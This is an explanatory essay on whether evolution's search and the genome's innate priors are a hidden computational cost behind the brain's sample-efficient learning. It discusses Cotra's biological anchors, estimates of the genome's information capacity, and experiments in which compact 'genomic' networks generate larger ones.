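# Evolution's search and innate priors as a hidden cost of the brain's efficient learning

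## The argument that evolution paid for the brain's cheap learning

People learn a great deal from little experience. A child learns a language from the talk around it, while machine-learning systems need far more data to reach a comparable command of language. One explanation is that natural selection shaped nervous systems over hundreds of millions of years and the genome passes the result to every newborn, so learning within a lifetime is only the last and least demanding stage. If so, engineers who want an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can) that learns as efficiently as a brain would have to make up for the earlier stages. A competing explanation is that the genome encodes a fairly simple learning algorithm, which engineers could write themselves without repeating evolution's search.

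The gap is easiest to see in language. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour encounters some 200 million by adulthood. He puts the training data of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives 33 trillion tokens for the larger of its two models, about 165,000 times the number of words in Patel's estimate for a person.

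Children also see and touch things. Patel allows that all the senses together might bring the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would shrink the ratio to between a hundred and a few thousand. He replies that blind people and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. This is a fair argument against the idea that either vision or hearing explains children's efficient learning, but it is weaker against the senses taken together, since a blind child still hears and touches.

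Nor does the brain's size close the gap, if present networks are any guide. The brain has perhaps 100 trillion synapses, more than the largest models have parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and larger networks do learn more from each token. But the usual scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to many training runs, gives a model's error as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Making N infinite removes the middle term and nothing else. The same error is then possible with less data, but only until the last term has grown by what the middle one was worth. For a model with the usual balance of size and data, Patel puts the saving at a factor of about ten. He concludes that people are on a different curve altogether, which supporters of either explanation could accept.

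The picture is less dramatic in terms of computation, which is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) studied how much computation it might take to train an AI that transforms the economy. Cotra estimated that a brain uses 10^24 FLOP from infancy to peak productivity, by multiplying 10^15 FLOP per second by 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years.

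The rate of computation is less certain than the time. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) starts from 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each of which passes on a signal between once a second and once every ten seconds. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, a range Carlsmith thinks plausibly covers learning too. Over a lifetime, that comes to 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek's larger model uses 49 billion parameters for each token, so by the common rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, its main training run took about 10^25 FLOP, which is inside the range for a brain. The brain therefore has a clear advantage in data, but its advantage in computation depends on how far the model falls short of a person and on which end of Carlsmith's range is right.

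Carlsmith estimated that 10^15 FLOP per second is probably enough to match the brain's performance given the right software, which may be very hard to create. The dispute over evolved priors is about where the brain's software came from and how hard it would be to develop a replacement.

### Evolution outside, learning inside

Two nested processes produce an adult brain. The outer one is evolution, in which mutation and sexual reproduction vary the genome, each genome directs the growth of a nervous system, and variants become more common when the animals carrying them leave more offspring. The inner one is lifetime learning, which covers all the changes that experience makes to one brain between its first activity and death. What an animal learns does not enter its genes, so it affects evolution only by helping the animal survive and breed.

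In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this picture central to an argument about AI. He likens evolution to a reinforcement algorithm whose reward signal is the number of progeny. He also points out that learning can change a synapse directly, whereas selection acts on synapses only through the genome's rules for wiring them up. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) makes the same distinction between evolution and learning in artificial networks. Evolution runs over many lifetimes and leaves an ability to learn tasks in the genome, while each lifetime runs over many tasks and leaves knowledge in the changeable connections.

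An artificial network that begins with random connections has had no such outer process, apart from whatever its designers built in. Its training must do the work of both evolution and learning, and Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would describe it about as well as "supervised learning". If he is right, a comparison of 33 trillion tokens with 200 million words includes both processes for the machine but only lifetime learning for the child.

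Learning to drive illustrates the difference between sample efficiency and compute efficiency. Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. By Patel's figure, a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Compute efficiency is how little computation the learner needs, and at 10^15 FLOP per second a brain performs about 7 × 10^19 FLOP in 20 hours. A learner can be more sample-efficient but less compute-efficient, since going over each lesson many times in memory reduces the practice needed but adds computation.

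The teenager also starts with a prior, which machine-learning researchers often call an inductive bias. A prior is anything a learner brings to its data that makes some conclusions easier to reach than others, such as structure, a learning rule, goals or knowledge. The teenager learned some of this prior over sixteen years of ordinary life, including that heavy things take time to stop. An evolved prior reaches the brain through the genome instead; a readiness to see the world as separate objects may be one. Search cost is the computation or the number of trials it took to find a design, as distinct from what it takes to run it. The 20 hours the teenager spends learning to drive include none of the search that produced a brain able to learn that quickly.

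### The argument and its rival

Put as premises and a conclusion, the hidden-cost argument runs:

1. The brain learns efficiently because of the priors it starts with.
2. Natural selection found those priors, and the genome carries them.
3. Finding them took an enormous amount of search.
4. Anyone who builds an equally efficient AGI must find or design equivalents.
5. So an efficient AGI will cost more than the computation in one brain's lifetime suggests.

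The brain almost certainly has priors of some kind. Zador illustrates why it needs them by asking what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10, but a polynomial of degree four, which has five free coefficients, can pass through all four numbers and then go to 42 or any other value. Singling out 10 requires a preference for simple rules, held before seeing the numbers. The no-free-lunch theorem generalizes this point. Every learning method does badly on some distribution of data, so a method that does well in this world must suit this world.

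It is harder to establish whether evolved priors explain the speed of human learning. Much of Zador's evidence concerns behaviour that animals hardly learn at all. Colts walk within hours, spiders are born ready to hunt, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig the same kind of burrow as their biological parents. These cases show that a genome can encode elaborate behaviour, but people have to learn skills such as algebra. The rat's sense of place is a closer comparison, because the tendency to form maps of space is innate but the content of each map is learned. Rat pups form these maps, in cells that fire at particular locations, the first time they explore outside the nest. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) reports that artificial networks learned faster when they started with a structure produced by simulated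 evolution.

There is also little dispute about the scale of evolution's search. Zador describes quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years, and Cotra estimates that all the nervous systems involved performed about 10^41 FLOP.

The amount of search evolution did doesn't establish how much a builder of artificial systems must do. Evolution "paid" only figuratively, since natural selection was under no pressure to keep the search short. Zador himself thinks that an artificial version of the process may be much faster. *Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) uses our evolutionary past to question whether people really learn from a few examples, yet it also recommends neuroscience as a shortcut to simulating evolution.

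Cotra makes modest use of this argument. She lists "baked-in priors" among several reasons why training might take more computation than a human lifetime. Researchers may need trial and error to build the priors in, or the model may need extra learning at the start to catch up. She allows a factor of about 1,000 for all the reasons together. A lifetime's computation multiplied by 1,000 is still about fourteen orders of magnitude less than evolution's total, and the conclusion that AGI will take "more" computation is compatible with any figure in that range.

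Supporters of the rival view rely on that gap. They can accept that the brain has priors and that selection found them, because a learning algorithm counts as a prior under the definition above. They read the first premise narrowly, attributing the brain's efficiency to a compact, general method rather than a large stock of inherited answers. They can also accept that evolution searched for an enormously long time. But they deny that the length of the search shows that what it found is hard to find, so they reject any version of the fourth premise that says replacing it takes vast resources. They think engineers can work the algorithm out, perhaps with help from neuroscience, and then run it with roughly the resources a brain uses in a lifetime.

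Patel leans this way. He argues that a genome is too small to hold anything like the parameters of a trained frontier model, so evolution more probably supplied hyperparameters (the settings that engineers choose before training) and loss functions (the measures of error or success that training tries to improve). The equivalent of training the parameters still happens within a lifetime. He adds that catching up with evolution might explain the trillions of tokens in a model's first training, but not the training that follows. By his account, models need material from hundreds of experts for each new skill, whereas an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors. If he is right, the first training has not given models whatever lets people learn quickly, though that missing part could still take a lot of computation to find.

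A compact algorithm may also be hard to find. Even descriptions only 100 bits long number 2^100, or about 10^30, which is too many for anyone to test. How much searching it takes to find the algorithm depends on how much guidance the searcher has along the way. Human engineers can use mathematics, run experiments and study existing brains, but how much these will help is an open question.

### Four things evolution may have supplied

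"Priors" covers several different things, and the price of replacing them need not be the same.

The most general candidate is a learning rule and an architecture, which determine how synapses change with experience and which neurons can connect to which. Engineers have already matched one piece of this by hand, without rerunning the evolution of the eye. Convolutional networks apply the same small filter across a whole image, which works because an object remains the same object when it moves. Zador notes that the wiring of the visual cortex partly inspired them. He also cites the long-standing conjecture that the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, consists of many copies of one basic circuit. If so, a single discovery might account for much of the neocortex, and copying it would take almost no further search. *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in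 physics* (2021) notes that the brain's learning rules and loss functions also evolved and may be much more complex than the ones machine learning uses, which is a reason for caution.

The genome also specifies reward circuits, which mark some states as good and others as bad and so steer what a brain learns. Patel reports that the scientist Adam Marblestone considers loss functions the more significant of evolution's finds. Someone building a machine could leave out some of the brain's reward functions, such as hunger, which a machine doesn't need. The others could be hard to get right even if each is short to write down, because a fault in a reward function may become apparent only after long training, in how the trained system behaves.

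Genes also set the developmental schedule, the timed order in which brain regions mature, become open to change and settle. The schedule might be only a list of timings, but testing one could require running a whole upbringing. At 10^24 FLOP per upbringing, comparing a thousand schedules would take 10^27 FLOP. Comparing them in small models might be enough, and would take less compute, if the results carried over to large ones.

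The last candidate is knowledge. Cotra's examples are an intuitive sense of what faces look like, how human languages are structured, where the edges between objects are, and how physics works. The genome's small size limits how much of this knowledge it can hold. Knowledge also has the most obvious substitute, since a machine can learn about faces and falling objects from recordings of them. This would require extra data and computation at the start of training, but not a repeat of evolution's search.

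Ten cases bear on what evolution supplied and what it would take to replace it: Cotra's estimate of evolution's computation, the capacity of the genome, the growth of the human brain from a primate one, newborn chicks in controlled surroundings, video games stripped of familiar cues, Steven Byrnes's account of innate rewards and developmental timing, computer experiments that evolve learners, language-model pretraining, the mapping of fly and mouse brains, and the argument that a sudden breakthrough in AGI is less likely if innate priors are hard to replace.

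## Cotra's estimate of the computation done by evolution

Cotra based her forecast of transformative AI on several biological comparisons, which she called anchors. Each anchor is a guess at how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. The evolution anchor is the highest, at 10^41 FLOP. It assumes that researchers' methods are about as efficient as natural selection, so training would take roughly as much computation as all nervous systems performed from the first animals with neurons to modern humans.

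### The calculation

Cotra's total is the product of three numbers:

total FLOP = (seconds since the first neurons) × (animals alive at one time) × (FLOP per second in each animal).

Nearly all animals have neurons, so Cotra dated the first nervous systems to when animals split from their nearest relatives, about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16.

The other two numbers come from nematodes, a phylum of tiny worms. Between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive at any moment, and Cotra used 10^21. The best-studied nematode, C. elegans, has about 7,500 synapses, and she assumed that each worm performs about 10^4 FLOP per second. All the nematodes together then perform 10^25 FLOP per second, and over 10^16 seconds they perform 10^41 FLOP.

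Cotra uses a worm to represent every animal because small animals are numerous enough to make up for their small brains. Seven billion people, at 10^15 FLOP per second each, perform a total of about 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, slightly less than the nematodes. There were also far fewer people for most of human history, whereas tiny animals were probably about as common as they are now.

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this anchor than on any other. She allowed for an error of about five orders of magnitude in how much computation training would take relative to evolution, with a wider margin below her estimate than above it.

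A human lifetime takes about 10^24 FLOP, so evolution's total is 10^17 times as large. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computation. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) gave the same estimate in September 2025, and Epoch AI still listed the run as the largest in July 2026. But developers often keep such figures secret. A forum post, *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, gives a newer but speculative figure of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, "probably" for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Evolution's total is about 2 × 10^14 times the Grok 4 figure and 8 × 10^13 times the speculative one.

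Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, training runs would reach 10^41 FLOP about 20 years after Grok 4, but much of the recent growth came from higher spending, which can't rise that fast for long. Reaching 10^41 FLOP through cheaper hardware alone would take longer. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI* reports that the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom expected matching evolution to take more than a century of Moore's law.

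### The lifetime and genome anchors

Cotra's reasoning for her higher anchors resembles the hidden-cost argument. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's parameters, had not become dramatically more sample-efficient in decades of use, so Cotra doubted that researchers could hand-design a learning rule as efficient as a person's. She thought they would more likely need meta-learning, in which an outer training process finds a network with its own, better way of learning. Her best guess was that natural selection had done something similar to animals, improving their brain architecture, motivation, attention, development and plasticity over hundreds of millions of generations.

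Meta-learning may take a lot of computation because it takes a long time to tell which of two learners is better. Cotra called the amount of experience needed for such a comparison the effective horizon length. It might be a second for predicting the next word, but she thought it might be as long as an animal generation, typically months or years, for the ability to pick up new skills.

The table lists Cotra's six hypotheses in order of the computation they require, with the weight she gave each one and medians from Epoch AI's 2022 summary. In the neural-network hypotheses, the model runs on somewhat more computation than a brain, and only the horizon length differs between them.

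| Hypothesis | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from infancy to about age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback over weeks to years | 10^37 | 15% |
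| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that training would take more computation than any of these. She thought one could defend 25%, but didn't see how anyone could defend 50%. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight partly because companies could already afford computation near the low end of its range, and none had trained a transformative model.

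The genome anchor is a compromise between the lifetime and evolution anchors. Evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, which is a far smaller space than that of all possible large brains. Cotra supposed that researchers might search a similarly small space with better methods than natural selection. The human genome holds about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes, so she assumed a model with that many parameters, running on 10^16 FLOP per second, with a horizon of about five years, or 1.6 × 10^8 seconds. She estimated the amount of data from a scaling law, but one trial per parameter is enough to show where the median comes from:

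10^16 × (1.6 × 10^8) × (7.5 × 10^8) ≈ 10^33 FLOP.

This is a hundred-millionth of the evolution anchor, though it is still a billion times a human lifetime.

Cotra doubted that researchers could soon build such a model. Ordinary networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter at each step, while a genome-like design would perform millions. To find one, researchers would have to work out how genes direct brain growth or invent something equally compact. Nobody knew whether gradient descent could search the space of such designs. She also tested the assumption on a smaller problem. A mouse's genome is about as large as a person's, but its brain needs much less computation. If the genome's size set the cost, a model that learned new video games as fast as a person should have cost about $2.25 million to train, but nobody had one in 2020. She found it more plausible that the genome's size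 indicates how many long trials an ordinary network would need, with cheaper data supplying the rest of its training.

The blogger Scott Alexander was more sceptical in *Biological Anchors* (2022). He pointed out that the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times larger than the human one and that most human genes have little to do with intelligence. A genome must also develop into a brain before anyone can evaluate it, and engineers, unlike evolution, probably don't have time for that.

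### Estimates from energy

Energy provides a check on the 10^41 estimate that doesn't depend on the number of worms. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, adapted an approach by Erdil, who converted the energy Earth receives from the Sun into computation at the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information (about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature). Animals are much less efficient than that, so Ahuja and Schmidt used two more realistic conversion rates. The rate at which a human brain turns energy into computation gave 6 × 10^40 FLOP. The rate for the whole human body, which spends most of its calories on things other than computation, gave 2 × 10^40. Both are four to six orders of magnitude below the result from the Landauer limit, which therefore lies between about 10^44 and 10^47.

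Ahuja and Schmidt call their figures conservative upper limits, because the average living thing probably computes less efficiently than a person. But the figures are rough, both because they depend on how much sunlight ends up powering nervous systems and because Ahuja and Schmidt published them in a draft they had not fully checked. About 1.7 × 10^33 joules of sunlight reach the Earth in 10^16 seconds, and a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. If all the sunlight had powered brains, the total would have been nearly 10^47 FLOP, so 6 × 10^40 corresponds to using less than a millionth of it. That share is plausible, since plants capture only about a thousandth of the sunlight and nervous tissue uses a small part of what animals eat. The figures' closeness to Cotra's is mildly reassuring about how much computation animals performed, but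 it doesn't show how much of that computation was necessary.

### The cost of simulating a world

Nuño Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that Cotra counted only the neurons. Rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating an environment, because how neurons behave depends on what the animal senses, which depends on its surroundings. Similarly, to train AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, researchers had to simulate the board as well as the network. Sempere didn't know how detailed a world would have to be for intelligence to evolve in it. The video game Minecraft runs on about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, while a supercomputer built just to model the atmosphere can perform 6 × 10^16. Simulating a whole planet in fine detail could take many orders of magnitude more computation than simulating the neurons.

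Readers of the post replied that simulating a world might take fairly little computation. One of them allowed 4 × 10^24 FLOP per second for the environment, which is less than half of what the neurons use and would hardly change the total. That is nearly 10^10 FLOP per second for each of the Earth's 5 × 10^14 square metres of surface, or about one powerful graphics card for every plot of ten metres by ten. Simulating empty regions coarsely could reduce the computation further. Sempere answered that animals and objects move between plots, so the edges would be awkward to simulate and the world would have to stay consistent.

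A budget of 4 × 10^24 FLOP per second is much less adequate if each worm needs its own detailed surroundings. Divided among 10^21 worms, it gives each one 4,000 FLOP per second, which is less than Cotra allowed for the worm's nervous system. The same reader calculated that giving every worm the computing power of a modest graphics card would raise the total by seven orders of magnitude, to about 10^48 FLOP.

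Other replies questioned whether the environment has to resemble nature. Supplying text takes almost no computation, and a video-game engine uses about as much as the programs that learn to play the game. But a fixed collection of text doesn't respond when a learner tries something out, and intelligence might never be an advantage in an environment that was too simple. Sempere thought his objection should change most people's forecasts only slightly. The objection matters more to anyone who treats 10^41 as a safe upper bound.

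### Reasons to expect a cheaper search

Cotra notes that food and habitat determined how many animals were alive, and these numbers were probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Most of the 10^21 worms were also not ancestors of people, and their lives tested genomes that never led to a large brain.

The total is very sensitive to which animals one includes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the relevant search took place in a single line of a million animals with mouse-sized brains over 100 million years. Cotra puts a mouse's brain at 10^12 FLOP per second, so this line would have performed

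10^6 × 10^12 × (3 × 10^15) = 3 × 10^33 FLOP,

which is about thirty million times less than 10^41. This is surely too narrow a count, because it leaves out the earlier evolution of nervous systems and the rivals, predators and prey that made intelligence useful. But nobody knows how much of the rest was necessary.

Each life also provided selection with very little information. An animal's number of surviving offspring is a single result, available only after weeks or years, and it depends on weather, disease and accidents as well as genes. If chance makes this number vary by as much as its average, it takes tens of thousands of lives to tell a 1% advantage from luck. Cotra expects that researchers could design less noisy tests of exactly the abilities they want. Gradient descent has a further advantage because it uses each batch of data to correct every parameter.

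Most selection was for traits other than learning, such as immune systems, limbs and digestion, which also affect survival. Mice can learn tricks even though their ancestors were selected for surviving as mice, so Cotra expects that a model the size of a mouse's brain would learn much better than a mouse if researchers trained it for learning alone.

There is some evidence that engineers can produce abilities with less computation than evolution used. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, with about 10^23 FLOP. Together, all the nervous systems in Cotra's estimate perform that much computation in a hundredth of a second. If engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. Cotra makes the same point about recognizing objects and controlling movement, abilities that natural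 selection also strongly favored. These examples are less relevant to the hidden-cost argument, which is about efficient learning. AlphaStar learned very slowly, playing the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, whereas professional players train for a few years.

### Whether evolution was lucky

Other corrections would raise the estimate. Cotra mentions that her count leaves out everything before true neurons, and that simulating the smallest animals' DNA might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. A deeper problem is that evolution's search may have succeeded by luck. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom examined the argument that engineers should be able to create human-level intelligence because blind evolution managed it. They objected that anyone considering the argument must live on a planet where evolution produced intelligent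 life, even if that happened on only one suitable planet in a billion. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because certain outcomes leave nobody to observe them.

If evolution succeeds on a fraction p of Earth-like planets, repeating the process until it works once would take about 10^41/p FLOP on average. With p at one in a million, that is 10^47. A single longer search might take less computation than many separate ones. If intelligence requires n very unlikely steps in sequence, the chance of completing them in time T grows roughly as T^n while that chance is small. Raising a one-in-a-million chance to reasonable odds would take about a million times as long if there is one such step, but only about ten times as long if there are six. Because p and n are unknown, the correction for luck could be anywhere from small to enormous.

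Shulman and Bostrom found part of an answer in convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar traits. Octopuses, crows and elephants are all clever in some ways, though the last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates was probably something like a flatworm. People would exist whether or not octopuses had become intelligent, so the selection effect doesn't explain octopus intelligence. That intelligence is therefore evidence that getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal is not very hard.

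Luck could still have played a part at two points. The ancestor these animals share may have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. The step from a clever animal to a human may also have been improbable, since it happened only once. The second possibility may matter less for estimating how much computation evolution needed to produce efficient learning. Cotra lists bees, mice, octopuses, squirrels, crows, dogs and chimpanzees among the animals that seem able to learn skills their ancestors never needed. If the most valuable priors are those that make such learning possible, evolution may have found versions of them repeatedly.

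The timing of evolution also suggests that the passage from apes to humans was not very unlikely. When several very unlikely steps all happen within a limited period, the expected gaps between them are equal, even if some steps are much harder than others. The Earth probably has hundreds of millions of years of habitability left, but the passage from apes to humans took only several million. A very unlikely step would rarely have happened so quickly once the apes it depended on had evolved. This inference is only probabilistic, and it doesn't apply to luck before there were apes.

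Philosophers also disagree about how much weight the selection effect deserves. Under the self-indication assumption, a person should favour theories on which more observers like them exist. This favours theories on which intelligence evolves easily, which offsets much of the selection effect. Philosophers who reject the assumption have to rely on convergence and timing instead.

### Later views of the anchor

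In his 2022 review, Alexander considered the evolution figure irrelevant "except as an extreme upper bound". He doubted that the evolution of Australia's marsupials was necessary for human intelligence. He also noted that the lifetime and evolution figures differ by seventeen orders of magnitude, which a pessimist might say barely constrains the answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who rejected Cotra's whole method, reluctantly suggested that the right comparison for training lies between evolution and a human childhood, which is hard to dispute but doesn't narrow the range.

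Cotra's forecast put transformative AI around 2050, and by 2022 she had moved her own estimate forward to 2040. Alexander returned to her report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) and concluded that the date had been too late mainly because she underestimated progress in algorithms. She had expected about 30% a year, and later estimates put it near 200%. He thought that the choice of anchors had mattered little. The highest and lowest cancel out, and the forecast barely changes if one keeps only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. (He gives the evolution anchor there as 10^45 FLOP, which is ten thousand times Cotra's figure.)

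*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, rejects this defence. It objects that nematodes account for over 90% of the evolution anchor, although the computation in individual worms has no bearing on how humans evolved. It argues that producing such a number is a serious reason to trust the method's other numbers less, even if the extremes happen to cancel out.

The reply is right that cancelling out gives no reason to believe the estimate of 10^41 FLOP. But the objection about worms doesn't undermine 10^41 as an upper bound, since leaving them out would only lower the estimate. The selection effect and the computation needed to simulate an environment are more serious problems for the upper bound, because either could raise the computation needed for a literal rerun of evolution far above 10^41 FLOP.

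## How much the human genome can carry into a brain

The results of evolution's search have to reach each new brain through a fertilized egg, mostly as DNA. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Specifying one of four bases at each position takes two bits, so the genome holds about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. DNA can contribute at most this much in total to a person's evolved priors, and the same DNA also has to cover the rest of the body.

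Selection preserves only a small part of this sequence. Biologists estimate how much by looking for purifying selection, which acts where small changes to the DNA tend to lower fitness. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, put the share at 7% or more. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, put the share under detectable selection below 15%, citing a 2014 estimate of 8.2% by Rands and colleagues. Between 7% and 15% of the genome is 54 to 116 megabytes, and a tenth is about 78 megabytes. The text of about 80 ordinary books would fit in 49 megabytes.

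But counting sites under selection can overstate how much information selection has put into a genome. Peck and Waxman explain why with the NK model, in which the effect of one site on fitness can depend on other sites. Suppose that a genome of 5 million sites starts as a random sequence and that every site interacts with every other. Evolution stops after about 17 beneficial mutations, because by then any single change makes the organism less fit. Purifying selection now acts on all 5 million sites, so the counting method gives 10 million bits. Yet selection has altered only about one site in 300,000, and the rest of the sequence is still random.

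Real genes interact less completely than that, but the example suggests that the functional tenth of the genome may contain less information than its length implies. Hledík and colleagues point out that many alternative sequences can do the same job, which also reduces the amount of information. But they think the remaining DNA could contain a good deal of information in total, spread over many sites where selection is too weak to detect.

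This uncertainty matters little when comparing the genome with the brain's wiring. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, so listing the target of each of 10^14 synapses would take 3.6 × 10^15 bits. That is about 600,000 times as many bits as the whole genome holds and 6 million times as many as its functional tenth, and it doesn't include the strength of any connection.

The genome of the worm C. elegans could in principle list every connection between its neurons. The genome has about 10^8 base pairs, or 2 × 10^8 bits, and the worm has only 302 neurons. A table of which neuron connects to which has 302 × 302 entries and takes about 91,000 bits, less than a two-thousandth of the genome. The human genome is too small for such a list of the brain's connections, so a person has to inherit rules for producing them. Zador named this constraint the genomic bottleneck.

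Some people object that DNA is not the whole description, because it does nothing without a cell to interpret it. In the comments on the LessWrong forum post *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, one reader guessed that lizard DNA in a human egg and womb would not produce a lizard. Another replied that complicated decoding cannot create useful design by itself. The game Minecraft generates a whole world from a short seed number, but finding a particular arrangement that takes 100 bits to describe would require trying about 2^100 seeds. Lifetime learning, however, does add useful information. A trained neural network, for example, is usually far larger than the code that trains it.

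That contrast supports Patel's view that the equivalent of training a network's parameters happens within a lifetime. At one byte each, the 49 billion parameters that DeepSeek's model uses for each token would take up 49 gigabytes, over 600 times the size of the functional tenth of the genome. That tenth could plausibly hold an architecture, a learning rule, a set of reward circuits and some knowledge, but it could not hold an adult's knowledge unless simple rules happened to generate that knowledge.

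### A small network that generates a large one

Simple rules can produce large networks. The instruction "connect to your four nearest neighbours" lays out a grid of any size, but a grid alone doesn't provide a skill such as spinning a web. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested whether compact rules could also produce networks that perform a particular task before any training.

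They used two artificial networks. The larger one, which they called the phenotype network, performed the task, and the smaller "genomic" network set the strengths of its connections. Each neuron in the phenotype network had a label made of binary digits, loosely comparable to the molecules on a real neuron's surface. The genomic network took the labels of two neurons as input and output the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of neurons set every connection in the phenotype network.

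Shuvaev and colleagues aimed to keep the genomic network small while also minimizing the large network's error before training. They fixed the genomic network's size and reduced the error by repeating a cycle. They trained the large network briefly on its task, trained the genomic network to reproduce the resulting connections, and used its imperfect reproduction as the large network's next starting point. After 500 rounds, the large network could start from the genomic network's output alone.

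The first task was to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The second was to sort small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten categories, such as cats and airplanes. A random network gets about 10% right on either task.

| Task | Parameters in large network | Parameters in genomic network | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
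| Digits | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Digits | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Photographs | 1,369,738 | 3,798 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

The large network for the video game BeamRider had 3.3 million parameters and still played well from the start after being compressed about 3,500-fold. Results for Space Invaders were similar.

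The results on learning speed are less favourable to the idea that a compact prior explains human efficiency. On the photographs, the compressed networks started with higher accuracy but then improved at the same rate as a network that had reached that accuracy from a random start. In a control on the digits, shuffling the generated connections reduced accuracy to chance, yet the network still learned markedly faster than usual, so some of the benefit came merely from having connection strengths in a suitable range.

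Transfer to new tasks was mixed too. Networks that started with the digit genome learned to recognize clothing somewhat more slowly than randomly initialized ones, apparently because they first had to unlearn digits. But a network that started with the photograph genome learned to read house numbers in about one pass through the data instead of 20. That was as fast as a network that had inherited every trained connection, although the genome had 92 times fewer parameters. When Shuvaev and colleagues transferred only the first layer, which responds to simple visual features, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes and the uncompressed one in 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers slowed learning.

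Compression also seemed to discourage strange solutions. Networks that learned from scratch to control a simulated cheetah often moved it by tumbling or sliding on its back, while those with a compressed start made it run normally. When the experimenters raised gravity by half, neither kind of network performed well at first, but those with a compressed start recovered much faster. The compression here was only 4.9-fold, so these results are weak evidence about a bottleneck as tight as the human genome.

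The experiments show that a short description can carry task-specific ability, and sometimes features that help with related tasks, but not that brains work this way. Shuvaev and colleagues say that their method isn't a realistic model of development, and that feeding trained connections back into the genome resembles Lamarckian inheritance, which real DNA doesn't allow. The parameter counts also leave out the architecture, the neuron labels and the training procedure, all of which the researchers supplied. For the photographs, the architecture was convolutional, which is already a strong prior about images.

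The genome also holds far less information than the cortex can. In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*, Koulakov, one of the study's senior researchers, puts the cortex's capacity at about 280 terabytes and says that existing technology can't match the 400,000-fold compression this implies. The smallest possible genomic network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so the method could in principle describe enormous networks, but that doesn't show such a network would do anything useful. The brain may not need that much compression if learning supplies most of the detail.

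### How fast selection can write to a genome

The genome's size limits how much information evolution could store in it. Several biologists have also tried to work out how quickly selection could add information to it, which would give a second limit.

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), Kimura measured information by improbability. If a gene variant spreads from one copy in 1,000 to every copy, the population gains log2(1,000), or about 10 bits. J. B. S. Haldane had shown that replacing one variant with another takes the same number of deaths whether selection is strong or weak. As *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) notes, this number of deaths corresponds exactly to the information gained.

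Kimura concluded that the rate at which a population gains genetic information is proportional to the fitness it loses while replacements are under way. Dividing that loss by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, gives the rate in bits per generation. His value for the loss was 0.199, which gives about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that evolution had accumulated about 10^8 bits, or 12.5 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began.

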